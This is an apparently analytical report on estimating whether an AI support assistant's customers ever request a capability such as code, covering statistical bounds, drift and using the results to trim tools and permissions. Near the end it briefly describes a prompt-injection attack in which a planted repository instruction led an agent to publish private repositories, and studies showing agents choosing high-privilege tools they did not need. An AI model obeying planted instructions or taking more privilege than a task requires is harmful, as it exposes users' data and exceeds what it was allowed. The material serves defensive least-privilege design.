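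An earlier method solved the equations by ordinary elimination, carrying the intervals through each step. It can use the high end of an interval in one place and the low end of the same interval in another, which makes the final range too wide. Li and colleagues prove that the ranges from their method, MaC-LP, are never wider than the older ones. In a simulation, the older ranges were about 23 percent longer on average with two classes and nearly 2,000 times as long with 200 or more. MaC-LP took under two seconds for 500 classes. It also gave shorter ranges on news articles, photographs and images from self-driving cars, including tests in which most classes had almost no members. But the comparisons report average lengths, and a range can be much shorter than the older one and still extend too high to call a class unused.

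In the company's three-class example, with the cheaper classifier and 500 labeled requests per class, MaC-LP would put code's share between zero and about 2.4 percent. The simple ceiling at the ordinary threshold is nearly as low, at 2.5 percent after allowing for chance. MaC-LP's range is this wide because the reference set contains only ten false positives from each of the two non-code classes. After the method divides the permitted error among twelve intervals, it can't rule out a false positive rate as low as 0.7 percent. At that rate, most of the 200 flagged requests would be code.

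Two of the method's conventions could mislead a company that wants to find absent classes. If no set of non-negative ratios fits the data, Li and colleagues set the affected class's range to exactly zero. A report would then show the class as certainly unused, when in fact one of the method's assumptions was wrong. And if the reference set has so few members of a class that the class's lower limits are all zero, the data place no upper limit on its share. The software then caps the ratio at 500, so the company should check whether a reported limit is only that cap.

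When the label shift assumption fails, more data can narrow the method's ranges without removing the error. In one experiment, Li and colleagues violated the assumption by spreading out the items within each class. They used the ranges to build a list of plausible classes for each item, and these lists should have included the true class at least 90 percent of the time. They did so 91 percent of the time with small samples, because the ranges were wide enough to cover the error, but only 87.5 percent of the time with 100,000 items.

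### Rare classes that resemble common ones

A strict threshold helps only if some code requests score much higher than non-code requests. When a class is both rare and hard to distinguish, there may be no way to test whether it is present.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, analyze a simple version of this problem. The scores of ordinary items follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. A small fraction ε of items follow the same curve moved up by a distance μ. For n items, they write ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r ln n), where β measures how rare the unusual items are and r how distinct. As n grows, a test can reliably tell whether any unusual items are present if r is greater than

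- β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1

If r is smaller than this, even the best test has false alarm and miss probabilities that add up to nearly one, so it does little better than guessing.

If 0.1 percent of 10,000 requests are for code, β is 0.75 and the formula requires the two curves to be about 2.1 standard deviations apart. A classifier with that separation could have 86 percent recall at a 14 percent false positive rate. With 100,000 requests at the same share, 1.5 standard deviations would be enough. If only two of the 10,000 requests were for code, the separation would have to be 3.1. The support company's classifier has a separation of about 3.3, which matches both its 90 percent recall at a 2 percent false positive rate and its 60 percent recall at 0.1 percent. It should therefore be able to detect ten code requests in a month,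 but two would be close to the limit.

These figures are rough because the theory describes what happens as n grows without limit. It also assumes that the company knows exactly how non-code requests score, including the very few that score highest. A sample of 1,000 labeled requests reveals little about those few, so the company will do worse in practice.

Donoho and Jin show that a test called higher criticism reaches this limit without knowing ε or μ. At each threshold, it counts the items above the threshold, subtracts the number expected if no unusual items were present, and divides the difference by its standard deviation. The test statistic is the largest of these values. When the curves are close together, the best threshold is about twice as far out as the average unusual item, even though few unusual items score that high.

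Real scores may not follow bell curves. Cai and Wu (2018), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derive a similar limit for a much wider range of distributions, beyond which every test fails. In the company's case, this limit would depend on how much more likely the most code-like messages are to come from code requests than from other traffic. Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, extends the result to items with many features and points out that reducing each item to a single number may discard useful information, so a class that looks undetectable from one classifier's score may be detectable from the full text. But if no test could detect code at a share of 0.1 percent, unlabeled traffic can't establish that code's share is below 0.1 percent.

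### Many classes, repeat customers and seasons

A company that checks 50 classes at 95 percent confidence each should expect some mistakes. For all 50 limits to hold together with 95 percent confidence, each needs 99.9 percent, which raises the 3 in the rule of three to 6.9. At 60 percent recall, a ceiling of 0.05 percent then takes about 23,000 requests without a confirmed flag instead of 10,000. This multiplier grows slowly as the list gets longer, reaching 12.9 for the 20,000 tasks in O*NET. Labeling examples of every class is a larger burden than the extra requests.

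The rule of three also assumes that requests are independent, but requests from the same customer tend to be alike. Suppose 500 customers send 20 requests each, for a total of 10,000, and the classifier has perfect recall. If it finds no requests for code, the rule puts a ceiling of 0.03 percent on code's share of traffic. But if a few customers ask for code often and the rest never do, the log is effectively a sample of 500 customers, and up to 0.6 percent of all customers might still ask for code. If half of those customers' requests were for code, code's share could be 0.3 percent, ten times the original ceiling.

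In less extreme cases, survey statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per customer and ρ is the correlation between requests from the same customer. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the 10,000 requests count as about 3,400 independent ones, and the ceiling is 0.09 percent. If the company doesn't know ρ, it can count customers instead of requests. Recall is then less of a problem, since a classifier with 60 percent recall would almost certainly flag at least one of ten code requests from the same person, unless that person always used wording it misses.

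Estimates from different days can also be correlated. Dobi and colleagues average their estimates over seven days and give a formula for how much this correlation increases the variance. If every pair of days had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be four times as large as with independent days, and a week of data would give less precision than two independent days. They therefore check the sensitivity of their alerts against past fluctuations instead of relying on the formula for independent days.

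Seasonal use, such as the license summaries that customers want every January, is harder to allow for. The company could log 110,000 requests from February to December without a confirmed flag. At 60 percent recall, the rule would put the share below 0.005 percent, but that bound applies only to those eleven months. Even several complete years of logs would help little. If a capability went unused in three consecutive years, and the years were independent, it could still be in use in up to 63 percent of years. The company will probably learn more by asking the people who know the business what happens in January, at the end of the tax year or when contracts come up for renewal.

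### Reading a sample of live requests

The company could also avoid most of these calculations by reading a random sample of its traffic. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen live requests are for code, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1 percent on code's share of traffic. Subtraction would need about 68,000 labels to reach the same limit. Reading a sample also requires no classifier or reference set and doesn't assume label shift, although requests from the same customer still count for less than independent ones.

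The choices for one month of 10,000 requests compare as follows, at thirty seconds per message and assuming that the readers find no code:

| Method | Reading time | Ceiling | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1,000 non-code requests and subtract false positives | 8 hours | 0.87% | Both error rates |
| Read the 10 messages flagged at the strict threshold | 5 minutes | 0.07% | Recall |
| Read 3,000 random messages | 25 hours | 0.10% | Readers' accuracy |
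| Read all 10,000 messages | 83 hours | 0.03% | Readers' accuracy |

The second ceiling accounts for uncertainty in a recall measured on 500 code requests, and the reading time excludes the work of collecting them. Reading the flagged messages takes by far the least time, and it is usually the best method for a class with distinctive requests. But it requires realistic examples of code requests, whereas a random sample can be used without them but takes a lot of reading when the tolerance is low.

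Pinterest uses a method that falls between the two. Its system samples content at random, with a higher chance of selecting items that have many views or a high risk score, then weights each item to correct for its chance of selection. Compared with sampling by views alone, this raised the fraction of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 while keeping the estimates unbiased. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderately favoring high scores narrowed the confidence interval by 46 percent. Favoring them very strongly made the interval 2.9 times as wide as in the moderate case, because a few items selected despite a low probability then had very large weights.

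Suppose the support company's sampling makes a code request ten times as likely to be drawn as an average request. Then 300 labeled messages without any code would give the same ceiling as 3,000 chosen at random. But the factor of ten only applies to code requests that the classifier scores highly, so the reduction in labeling again depends on the classifier's recall. The company also can't use the usual confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the sample contains no code, the estimate and its calculated standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero.

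A language model could read the requests. Pinterest found that this cut costs more than tenfold, but it reintroduces false positives, so a person should check whatever the model labels as code. People also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators look for defects in 80 conversations, and one found 15 while the other found 9, with 8 in common. If a reader missed half of all code requests, the ceiling would double. Requests for code should be easier to spot than faults in a long conversation, but the company can test its readers by mixing a few known examples into the sample.

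If the company's privacy promises allow it, a sensible routine would be to read the ten flagged messages and 300 random ones each month, which takes about two and a half hours. In the first month, the random messages can show only that code's share is below 1 percent, but that is enough to reveal a classifier that misses most of a common class. After ten months, there would be 3,000 random messages. If none was for code and customers' habits hadn't changed, they would support a ceiling of 0.1 percent on code's share without relying on the classifier.

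## How detection of absent classes fails, and how to check for it

More traffic and more labels reduce sampling error, but they don't help if customers start writing differently or the classifier starts making different mistakes. Either change can make an unused capability look used or hide one that is in use. The closest direct test of how well software recognizes an absent class comes from medicine.

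### Two groups of patients without a subtype

*Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* trained a classifier to sort breast tumors into six subtypes by the activity of 412 genes. The training data came from 958 patients in the METABRIC collection, 9.5 percent of whom had the claudin-low subtype. The study applied the classifier to 987 patients in the Cancer Genome Atlas, and a version using fewer genes to another group of 266. The labels in both test groups follow the PAM50 standard, whose five subtypes do not include claudin-low.

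According to those labels, claudin-low's share is zero in both groups. The classifier nevertheless assigned 7.6 percent of the Cancer Genome Atlas patients to it. EM, which is supposed to correct such errors, lowered that only to 7.5 percent. In the smaller group, EM estimated 7.2 percent. When the researchers ruled out claudin-low in advance, EM raised the classifier's accuracy on the Cancer Genome Atlas from 73.8 to 80.7 percent. Without that constraint, EM raised it only to 76.0 percent.

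The study concludes that researchers should take the list of possible classes from a dataset's documentation, not infer it from predictions. The support company can't follow this advice, because no document lists what its customers will ask for.

But some patients may still have had claudin-low tumors, because PAM50 has no claudin-low category and would have given them one of its five labels. In a follow-up analysis of 694 patients, the classifier labeled 64 as claudin-low, and 60 of these had tumors without estrogen or HER2 receptors, as claudin-low tumors usually are. Some of the 64 may well have had the subtype. EM's estimate of 7.5 percent could therefore have been roughly the true share of patients with claudin-low tumors, even though no patient had that label.

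The same confusion could arise at the support company. If the people who label live requests have no "writing code" category and file requests for scripts under product questions, they will record no coding requests, however many customers make them.

### 720 simulated groups

The researchers also simulated 720 groups of patients with known class shares. They used six sets of absent classes and three strengths of covariate shift (here, a change in the patients' measurements). They either kept the shares of the remaining classes or changed them at random, and ran each combination 20 times. One of the six sets was empty, so 120 of the groups had no absent class.

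The study counts a class as absent if its share is below 2 percent, or below a tenth of its share in the training data. That definition is loose for the support company, because 2 percent is twenty times its tolerance of one in a thousand.

Six detectors then tried to identify the absent classes. In this table, precision is the fraction of classes reported absent that really were, and recall is the fraction of absent classes that the detector found:

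| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms in 120 groups with nothing absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain EM | 0.920 | 0.685 | 0.786 | 17 |
| Calibrated EM | 0.577 | 0.876 | 0.696 | 73 |
| Importance-weighted EM | 0.540 | 0.544 | 0.542 | 56 |
| Probability frequency | 0.548 | 0.902 | 0.682 | 87 |
| Geometric | 0.467 | 0.154 | 0.232 | 27 |
| Never predicted | 1.000 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0 |

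The last detector reports a class as absent only if the classifier never predicts it. Its reports were never wrong, but it found fewer than one in a hundred absent classes, because a classifier nearly always predicts an absent class a few times by mistake.

Calibrated EM compares each group with resampled training data to decide how small a class's estimated share must be to count as evidence of absence. The importance-weighted version first reweights the training data to look more like the group. Both gave far more false alarms than plain EM, although they were meant to limit them. When the shares had changed, calibrated EM reported an absent class in 57 of the 60 groups where no class was absent, probably because it treated any fall in a class's share as absence.

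Plain EM did best overall, but its results depended heavily on the conditions. In groups with at least one absent class, its F1 was 0.995 when neither the measurements nor the shares had changed, and 0.543 with the strongest covariate shift and changed shares. All 17 of its false alarms came from groups with changed shares. Some of these may not have been real errors. If the study drew the new shares from a flat Dirichlet distribution over six classes, nearly half of the groups would have had at least one class below 2 percent by chance.

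The researchers also tried a method without a cutoff. It fitted the data with every list of four, five or six classes and chose the best one after penalizing longer lists. It left out at least one class in 27 of 30 groups that had no absent classes.

### Merged classes and rare classes

In further simulations, the researchers varied how a class went missing. In some groups, they recorded one class under a similar class's label. When they recorded Luminal B tumors as Luminal A, the classifier's accuracy was 79.4 percent, which looks fine, but it would have been 12 points higher if Luminal B had been removed from the classifier's possible labels. Detection of the missing label was only partly successful, with an F1 of 0.767.

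In other groups, the researchers cut a class to a tenth of its usual share without removing it. Detection then had an F1 of 0.967 for claudin-low, 0.067 for Luminal B and zero for Luminal A. The 2 percent cutoff probably explains much of this difference, which the researchers describe as detection failing for the classes that matter most. A tenth of claudin-low's usual share is about 1 percent, but a tenth of Luminal A's is 3.6 percent, which is above the cutoff, so a detector that estimated it correctly would not call the class absent.

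The support company should therefore define absence by its own tolerance when it tests a detector. A detector with a 2 percent cutoff could score very well in a test and still report code as unused in a month with 150 code requests.

### Whether EM has any signal

The breast-cancer study explains the 7.5 percent by saying that EM "has no signal with which to push that mass to zero", because false positives look just like uncertain members of a rare class. This is wrong as a general claim. If label shift holds exactly and the classifier can distinguish the classes, it predicts an absent class less often than it would a rare one, and EM's estimate approaches zero with enough data. The study's F1 of 0.995 without shifts shows that the signal exists. The study also cautions that its results don't rule out success under other models.

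González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, sorted Amazon reviews into positive and negative and varied the share of each. In the most extreme tests, one class made up 98 percent of the training reviews and none of the 500 test reviews. Counting was off by about 74 percentage points. EM was off by 0.1 points when one class was missing and 1.6 when the other was.

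EM didn't stop too early on the breast-cancer data either, because the study ran it until no share changed by more than one in a million. In the support company's example, that rule would leave an estimate of about 0.02 percent for code, far below 7.5 percent.

A change in the data is a more likely cause. A version of the classifier that also used clinical and DNA-methylation data wrongly called 4 of 187 held-out METABRIC patients claudin-low, about 2 percent. If the Cancer Genome Atlas had no claudin-low tumors, the false positive rate there was 7.6 percent. The difference is largest for the Normal-like subtype. The classifier called at most one of 16 Normal-like patients claudin-low in METABRIC, but 16 of 36 in the Cancer Genome Atlas. The two versions of the classifier aren't identical, but this looks much more like within-class drift or unlabeled claudin-low tumors than a lack of signal.

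The study's data preparation could have caused some of the drift. To make the groups comparable, the study replaced each gene reading with a value based on the patient's rank within the group. That rank depends on who else is in the group, and Luminal A patients made up 51 percent of the Cancer Genome Atlas but 36 percent of METABRIC. The same tumor could therefore get different values in the two groups, which violates the label shift assumption even if the biology is identical.

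Poor calibration may also have contributed. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the error in maximum-likelihood estimates, when label shift holds, to miscalibration and limited data. Its method reduces miscalibration by penalizing overconfident answers during training. The support company could instead recalibrate its classifier on the reference set, but that would not correct for drift in live traffic.

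### Both errors in the support company's log

Suppose the company adds a programming interface to its product, and customers begin pasting snippets of code into their product questions. The classifier now labels 5 percent of product questions as code instead of 2 percent. Nobody has asked the assistant to write any. With 70 percent product questions and 30 percent summaries, the flag rate is

0.70 × 5 + 0.30 × 2 = 4.1 percent

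and inversion gives (4.1 − 2) / 0.88, or about 2.4 percent. The company would report 239 code requests a month when there were none. Chance can't explain a figure this large, so the company would have no statistical reason to doubt it.

The opposite error is more dangerous for a company that wants to remove a capability. Suppose that 0.5 percent of requests are for code, or 50 a month, and that customers have started writing their other requests more clearly, so the false positive rate for both other classes falls to 1 percent. The flag rate is then

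0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 90 = 1.4 percent

and the estimate is −0.6 percent. Software that replaces negative estimates with zero would report that nobody asks for code.

The original negative estimate would be a warning, because it is almost four standard deviations below zero. But a smaller fall in the false positive rate could hide the 50 requests without warning.

The ceiling from earlier sections, flag rate divided by recall, still holds in both cases because recall hasn't changed. It is 4.6 percent in the first case and 1.6 percent in the second. Both are far above the tolerance, so the company could not call code unused in either month without reading some messages.

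González and colleagues discuss a possible remedy for the first error. They point out that a class often changes because the shares of its hidden subclasses change, such as the individual species of plankton that biologists count as one group. If the subclasses were on the list, ordinary label shift would hold. The company could make "product question with pasted code" a separate class with its own error rates, but it would first have to notice the snippets and collect labeled examples of them.

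### What happens when label shift only roughly holds

The label shift assumption rarely holds exactly. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) give the example of COVID-19, where treatments, patients' ages and the virus itself changed along with the share of people infected. They built 560 pairs of image, text and tabular datasets in which both the class shares and the items within each class changed. They then applied methods designed for exact label shift to these pairs.

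The estimated shares were often accurate enough to be useful. When the shares had changed a lot, adjusting a classifier with the estimates usually improved its accuracy. Adapting the classifier to the unlabeled new data before estimating the shares also improved the estimates for images, and for tables when the shares had changed a lot. For text, it often made them slightly worse. The paper concludes that success depends on how the items within each class change, and that nobody had yet described this dependence mathematically. Its measure of success adds up errors across all classes, so it doesn't show how often an absent class appeared to be present.

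In tests on reviews, González and colleagues found that many methods that work well when class shares change work poorly under other kinds of change, and that no method worked for every kind. Adjusted count occasionally failed even when only the shares had changed. Of its 100 worst results, 46 came from classifiers whose recall and false positive rate were nearly equal, and 36 involved clipping an estimate that fell outside the range from zero to one.

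The clearest real example of a false zero comes from traffic accidents. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues, 2026) used 4.9 million crash records from four US states to estimate what fraction of crashes involved an animal. Its classifier used details such as the hour and the lighting, but no field that named an animal. On held-out records like those the classifier was trained on, maximum likelihood estimated the fraction with an average error of 0.06 percentage points.

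The researchers then trained on three states and estimated the share of crashes involving animals in the fourth. For Colorado, the estimate was 3.6 percent and the recorded share was 3.8 percent. For Iowa, the estimates were between 1 and 3 percent, but the recorded share was 14 percent. For Illinois, the estimates were effectively zero, although the state had recorded about 93,000 crashes involving animals, or 5.3 percent of its total.

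In every state, the classifier still scored an animal crash higher than another kind of crash at least 96 percent of the time. But all the scores in Illinois were much lower than in the other states, so estimators that relied on the old scale found almost no animal crashes there. A company could make the same mistake if it tested its classifier on another company's requests, found that it ranked them well, and assumed that the error rates would carry over too.

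*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) extends EM to an assumption that includes both covariate shift and label shift as special cases. A company that used this method would still have to assume that its traffic had changed in a way the assumption allows.

### EM with many classes

A long list of capabilities creates another problem for EM. *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment* (Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani, 2020) tested EM on Reuters news stories with randomly chosen class shares. With two classes and a calibrated classifier, EM reduced the error in the shares by an average of 43.5 percent compared with counting. With an uncalibrated classifier, it increased the error by 72.7 percent.

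They also tried 5, 10, 20 and 37 classes. As the number grew, EM took longer to settle, often didn't settle within the 1,000-round limit, and eventually gave worse estimates than counting. This seems to conflict with the 2026 comparison by Moreo and colleagues, in which EM clearly beat counting on datasets with up to 100 classes. The amount of data may explain part of the difference, since each Reuters test used only 1,000 training stories, or about 27 per class with 37 classes. The support company should be cautious about running EM on all 41 of O*NET's general activities with a few dozen examples of each.

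### The lack of tests on language-model traffic

No published study appears to have tested whether these methods can recognize an absent class in requests sent to a language model. The closest work measures topics or grades models' answers.

*ShareChat* (2025) sorts users' messages from five chatbot platforms into 24 topics with a small language model. The model was right on 82 percent of a sample of 100 messages that two of the researchers had labeled. A classifier with that error rate could easily put several percent of traffic into a topic that nobody raised.

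*AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian tendencies in language models, does correct its counts, by applying adjusted count to the judgments of a model that grades other models' answers. Its uncertainty estimates include the error in the measured recall and false positive rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) extends the correction to several categories. In its simulation, the uncorrected judge used middle scores too often and extreme scores too rarely, and a correction based on 200 labeled items removed much of this bias. These results suggest that the correction works for language-model classifiers when the measured error rates are accurate, but they don't show what happens when real traffic drifts.

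### What could change in an assistant's traffic

Without such tests, the support company has to work out what might change its error rates, such as new customers. If it starts selling to software developers, their product questions will contain more code, and their requests for scripts may be shorter and more technical than those in the reference set.

A new system prompt (the standing instructions the company gives the model) can have a similar effect. It changes the assistant's replies, and therefore what customers write after their first message. If the assistant starts asking for the exact error message, many customers will paste one in, and the classifier may label those messages as code.

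The classifier can change while the traffic stays the same. If it is a language model hosted by a third party, an update may change its error rates. This is the easiest cause to deal with, because the company can run the new version on the same 1,500 reference requests and build a new confusion matrix without labeling any more requests.

Refusals cause a different problem, because they can make an accurate estimate of traffic a poor guide to what customers need. If the assistant declines every request for code, customers who have asked once may not ask again, and code's share could fall almost to zero while many of them still want it. The requests might return if a later version stopped refusing. The company should therefore look at traffic from before the refusals began, or at the first few messages from new customers.

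Some people may also word a request to look like ordinary business, perhaps because the assistant refused a plainer version. The classifier could miss nearly all of these requests, and the company wouldn't find out by measuring recall on examples that cooperative employees wrote. Every method described so far, including the ceiling, assumes that people don't adapt their wording to avoid the classifier. An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that nobody is deliberately misusing a capability.

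Average error rates can also hide differences within conversations. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that when language models labeled forum comments, their errors varied with the structure of the conversation, including whether a comment addressed someone as "you". Correcting for measured error rates did not fix the results. The same bias did not appear in dialogues with chatbots, which is mildly reassuring for the support company, but it would still be sensible to measure error rates separately for first messages and follow-ups.

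### Checking the fit

The easiest check uses data the company already has. From the estimated shares, the company calculates how often the classifier should have given each answer, then compares this with the answers it actually gave. In the month with the hidden code requests, the classifier should have produced 200 flags if the code share were zero, but it produced only about 145. The gap is much too large to be chance, so at least one error rate must be wrong.

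This check doesn't always work. In the month with pasted snippets, the cheaper classifier from earlier would have labeled 63.9 percent of messages as product questions, 32.0 percent as summaries and 4.1 percent as code. Inversion turns these rates into shares of 67.5, 30.1 and 2.4 percent, which reproduce the three rates exactly. Inversion can always find an exact solution when there are as many answers as classes, so the only sign of a problem would be an impossible share, such as a negative one.

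The company can make the check stricter by counting the messages that pass a higher threshold, one that catches 60 percent of code requests. If there really were 239 code requests, about 153 messages should pass. If only 20 did, most of the original flags would probably not be code requests. But if product questions with snippets scored as highly as real code requests, this count couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

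### Inserting known requests

Next, the company can measure the whole system's recall by inserting known code requests into a copy of the log, as described earlier. This check doesn't detect false positives. If the company added 100 code requests to the month with pasted snippets, the estimate would correctly rise from 2.4 to about 3.4 percent, so the check would pass even though the original 2.4 percent was entirely wrong.

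Bello and colleagues ran a similar test by relabeling half of Colorado's known animal crashes as ordinary crashes. Their method estimated the missing share at 1.89 percent, and the true figure was 1.91 percent. But when they applied their estimators to Illinois, they detected almost no animal crashes. A company that runs the test only on old requests could be misled in the same way.

Checking for false positives requires reading live messages. Dobi and colleagues show that the count should be corrected with error rates measured on a random part of the same stream, with the same weighting. The company could start by reading a random 50 of the 410 flagged messages, which would take about 25 minutes. If none was a request for code, the company could be fairly confident that at most 6 percent of the flags were correct. With a recall of 90 percent, code's share would then be at most about 0.27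 percent, so the estimate of 2.4 percent would be wrong.

### Testing classes with known shares

The company can also test its method on messages whose contents it already knows. For example, if its staff have read 3,000 random messages and found no code requests, the estimated share of code in those messages should be close to zero. With a false positive rate of 2 percent, the classifier should flag about 60 of them. If all the messages came from the period with pasted snippets, it would flag 123 instead, and the company would know that its error rates were out of date.

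The check also needs a class that is known to be present, because a method that always outputs "absent" would pass the first test. Refunds could serve as that class. If the refund tool's records show that at least 80 customers asked for refunds and the method estimates that nobody did, the method has failed. A harder test is to mix code requests into the 3,000 messages at a share just above the tolerance and count how often the method classifies code as absent.

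Success with one class doesn't guarantee success with another, because some classes are harder to recognize. Refund requests tend to use the word "refund", while a request for a script may look much like a question about exporting data. The company should choose test classes that are about as hard to recognize as the one it wants to rule out.

### Repeating the estimate

Finally, the company can repeat the estimate for different months, groups of customers and classifiers. If the estimated share of code jumps from zero to 2.4 percent in the week the programming interface launches, the company has a good reason to read some of the flagged messages. But repeating the estimate over time reveals only changes, so if the reference set never resembled the company's customers, the estimate could be equally wrong every month.

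A second classifier can expose errors that the first one makes consistently. Suppose the second classifier has the same error rates as the first on the reference set, but labels 3 percent of the product questions as code in the month with snippets, where the first labels 5 percent. It would give an estimate of 0.8 percent. Because the two classifiers' estimates differ, at least one must be wrong, and in this example both are.

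Agreement between two classifiers is less informative than disagreement, because both may make the same mistakes. This risk is especially high for repeated answers from one language model. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats such answers as correlated, so ten identical answers are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that language models' reports alone can't determine a class's true share, and that assumptions about their error rates may narrow it only to a range.

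The second classifier should therefore work differently from the first. A search for the names of programming languages would miss many requests for code, but it would probably make different mistakes than a language model would.

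## Using the result to restrict a model and its tools

If the finding that customers don't ask for code passes these checks, the company can use it to estimate the most it would lose by removing the capability. The finding doesn't measure how much damage the assistant could do by writing or running code, or predict whether customers will need code next year.

### When a low share justifies removal

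Suppose readers confirm one code request among a month's flagged messages. At 60 percent recall, that puts a ceiling of 0.08 percent on code's share, or 8 of the 10,000 requests. If each refused request costs the company $20 in staff time and goodwill, removing code costs at most about $160 a month. Removal is worthwhile if

ceiling × monthly requests × cost per refusal < monthly chance of an incident × cost of the incident

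where the incident is one that removal would prevent. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance each month of an incident costing $200,000, the right-hand side is $200 and the company should remove code.

If the chance were one in 2,000, the right-hand side would be only $100. That is less than the $160 cost of refusing code requests, but $160 is an upper limit, so removing code could still be worthwhile. One confirmed request at 60 percent recall suggests about two code requests a month, which would cost $33 to refuse. A longer log could settle the question. If each of the next four months also had one confirmed request, the upper limit would fall to 3.5 requests a month, or $70, and removing code would be worthwhile.

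Traffic can be used to estimate only the cost of removing a capability. The chance of an incident has to be estimated from security reviews and other companies' experience, and any figure will be rough. It may be easier to calculate how often removal would have to prevent an incident to be worth the cost. If removal costs $160 a month and an incident costs $200,000, removal would have to prevent more than about one incident a century.

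The company also has to count the requests it would block by mistake. Enforcing the restriction with its classifier at the ordinary threshold would block about 200 product questions and summaries a month, at a cost of $4,000. The strict threshold would block about ten, at a cost of $200, but it would let through 40 percent of code requests and so prevent less harm. Switching off a code-execution tool would not block any product questions. A ceiling of 0.08 percent could therefore justify switching off the tool without justifying a filter on messages.

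An average of $20 can also hide a rare request that matters a great deal. Suppose that once every two years a customer needs a script to export its records before a court deadline, and the company would lose a $50,000 contract if the assistant refused. That loss averages about $2,100 a month, thirteen times the $160. The company would need about ten years of logs without a confirmed flag to show from traffic alone that such requests occur less than once every two years. Giving refused customers a person to contact would reduce the risk much sooner.

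Uses that occur once a year cause a similar problem. If an eleven-month log contains no requests for license summaries, the estimated cost of refusing them could be below $10 a month. If 500 customers then asked for one in January, the refusals would cost $10,000.

### Permissions that nobody uses

Tools and permissions are the easiest things to restrict, because software records each use and the company can withdraw a permission without changing the model. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites two different measures of how much unneeded access computer systems grant. In one vendor's analysis, identities used 1 percent of their permissions, and in a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8 percent had too much access.

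The 1 percent comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which draws on more than 500 risk assessments of cloud systems. More than 60 percent of identities, which can be people, applications or scripts, had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. Microsoft recommends cutting permissions back to match past activity and granting more on demand, and sells a product that does this. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) updates the 1 percent figure to 2 percent.

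The 1 percent figure is less surprising given how many permissions the identities had. The cloud platforms offer more than 40,000, and over half of the identities had all of them, so an administrator who used 400 would still be using only 1 percent. The figure is good evidence that organizations grant access in bulk, but it doesn't show that they could safely withdraw the other 99 percent. For example, a 90-day window would miss a permission that a company needs only for its annual accounts.

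The GitHub figure describes the permissions workflows had, not the ones they used. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, examined the configuration files of 447,238 workflows, which are scripts that test or publish code automatically. Only about 900 of these files set any permissions. The other 99.8 percent kept GitHub's default, which let the workflows change the repository as well as read it. Some presumably needed to make changes, and the sample probably contains more workflows that do so than a random one would, because the researchers found the repositories by searching for activity by GitHub's workflow bot.

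Changing a default can do more than asking each developer to choose. GitHub (2023) made read-only access the default for new organizations and for new repositories outside organizations, but left existing ones alone. In *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Huang and Lin followed 18,938 workflows in popular projects that predated the change. The fraction that set no permissions fell only from 84.7 percent in December 2022 to 74.9 percent in September 2024. The support company could likewise start each new assistant with few permissions instead of trying to remove them later.

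Noyan proposes an architecture that sets an agent's permissions from three sources. Each role has a ceiling, which is the most that an agent in that role can ever hold. A classifier reads the current task and grants only the permissions it seems to need. A list of forbidden combinations blocks permissions that are dangerous together. For the support assistant, the role's ceiling might include reading customer files, issuing refunds and sending email. A password question would need none of these. The company might also forbid the assistant from both reading customer files and emailing outside addresses in the same task.

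Finding that a capability is unused is most relevant to the role's ceiling, since a permission that no task needs can be removed from it. The finding doesn't help identify dangerous combinations of permissions. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to copy its user's private repositories and publish them. Reading and publishing may both be common and legitimate, so measuring how often each is used wouldn't reveal the danger of combining them. Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons, but has not yet shown how well the proposed architecture performs.

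### Testing whether a task needs a tool

Records of tool use can overstate what a deployment needs, because agents often choose a more powerful tool than necessary. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, and any of the six could complete it. Six of the models used a high-privilege tool in more than 30 percent of tasks, while the three with the lowest rates did so in less than 10 percent.

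Temporary errors made unnecessary use of high-privilege tools more common. GPT-5.2 went straight to a high-privilege tool in only 5 tasks, but it turned to one in 35 more after two low-privilege tools had failed with errors such as a lost connection. If the support assistant's connection to its customer database is unreliable, the assistant's log could show regular use of an administrator tool that it never needed.

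Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, test necessity directly by taking tools away. They run a task in a sandbox, a simulated environment that they can reset, with the tool available and then without it. The necessity of tool t for a task is

P(success with t available) − P(success with t removed)

where the other available tools stay the same. Trying every combination of tools would take too long, so they train a model on a limited number of runs to predict the rest. They used 512 runs for each of three benchmarks, or about 3.6 hours if run one at a time.

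In one example, an operations assistant with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Removing the tool that reads cloud files cut the assistant's success rate from 93 to 5 percent. Removing the command-line tool had no measurable effect, although the assistant had used it in 31 percent of runs. Without it, the assistant read a copy of the logs instead. A method based on frequency of use would have kept the command-line tool, which is one of the riskiest tools an agent can have.

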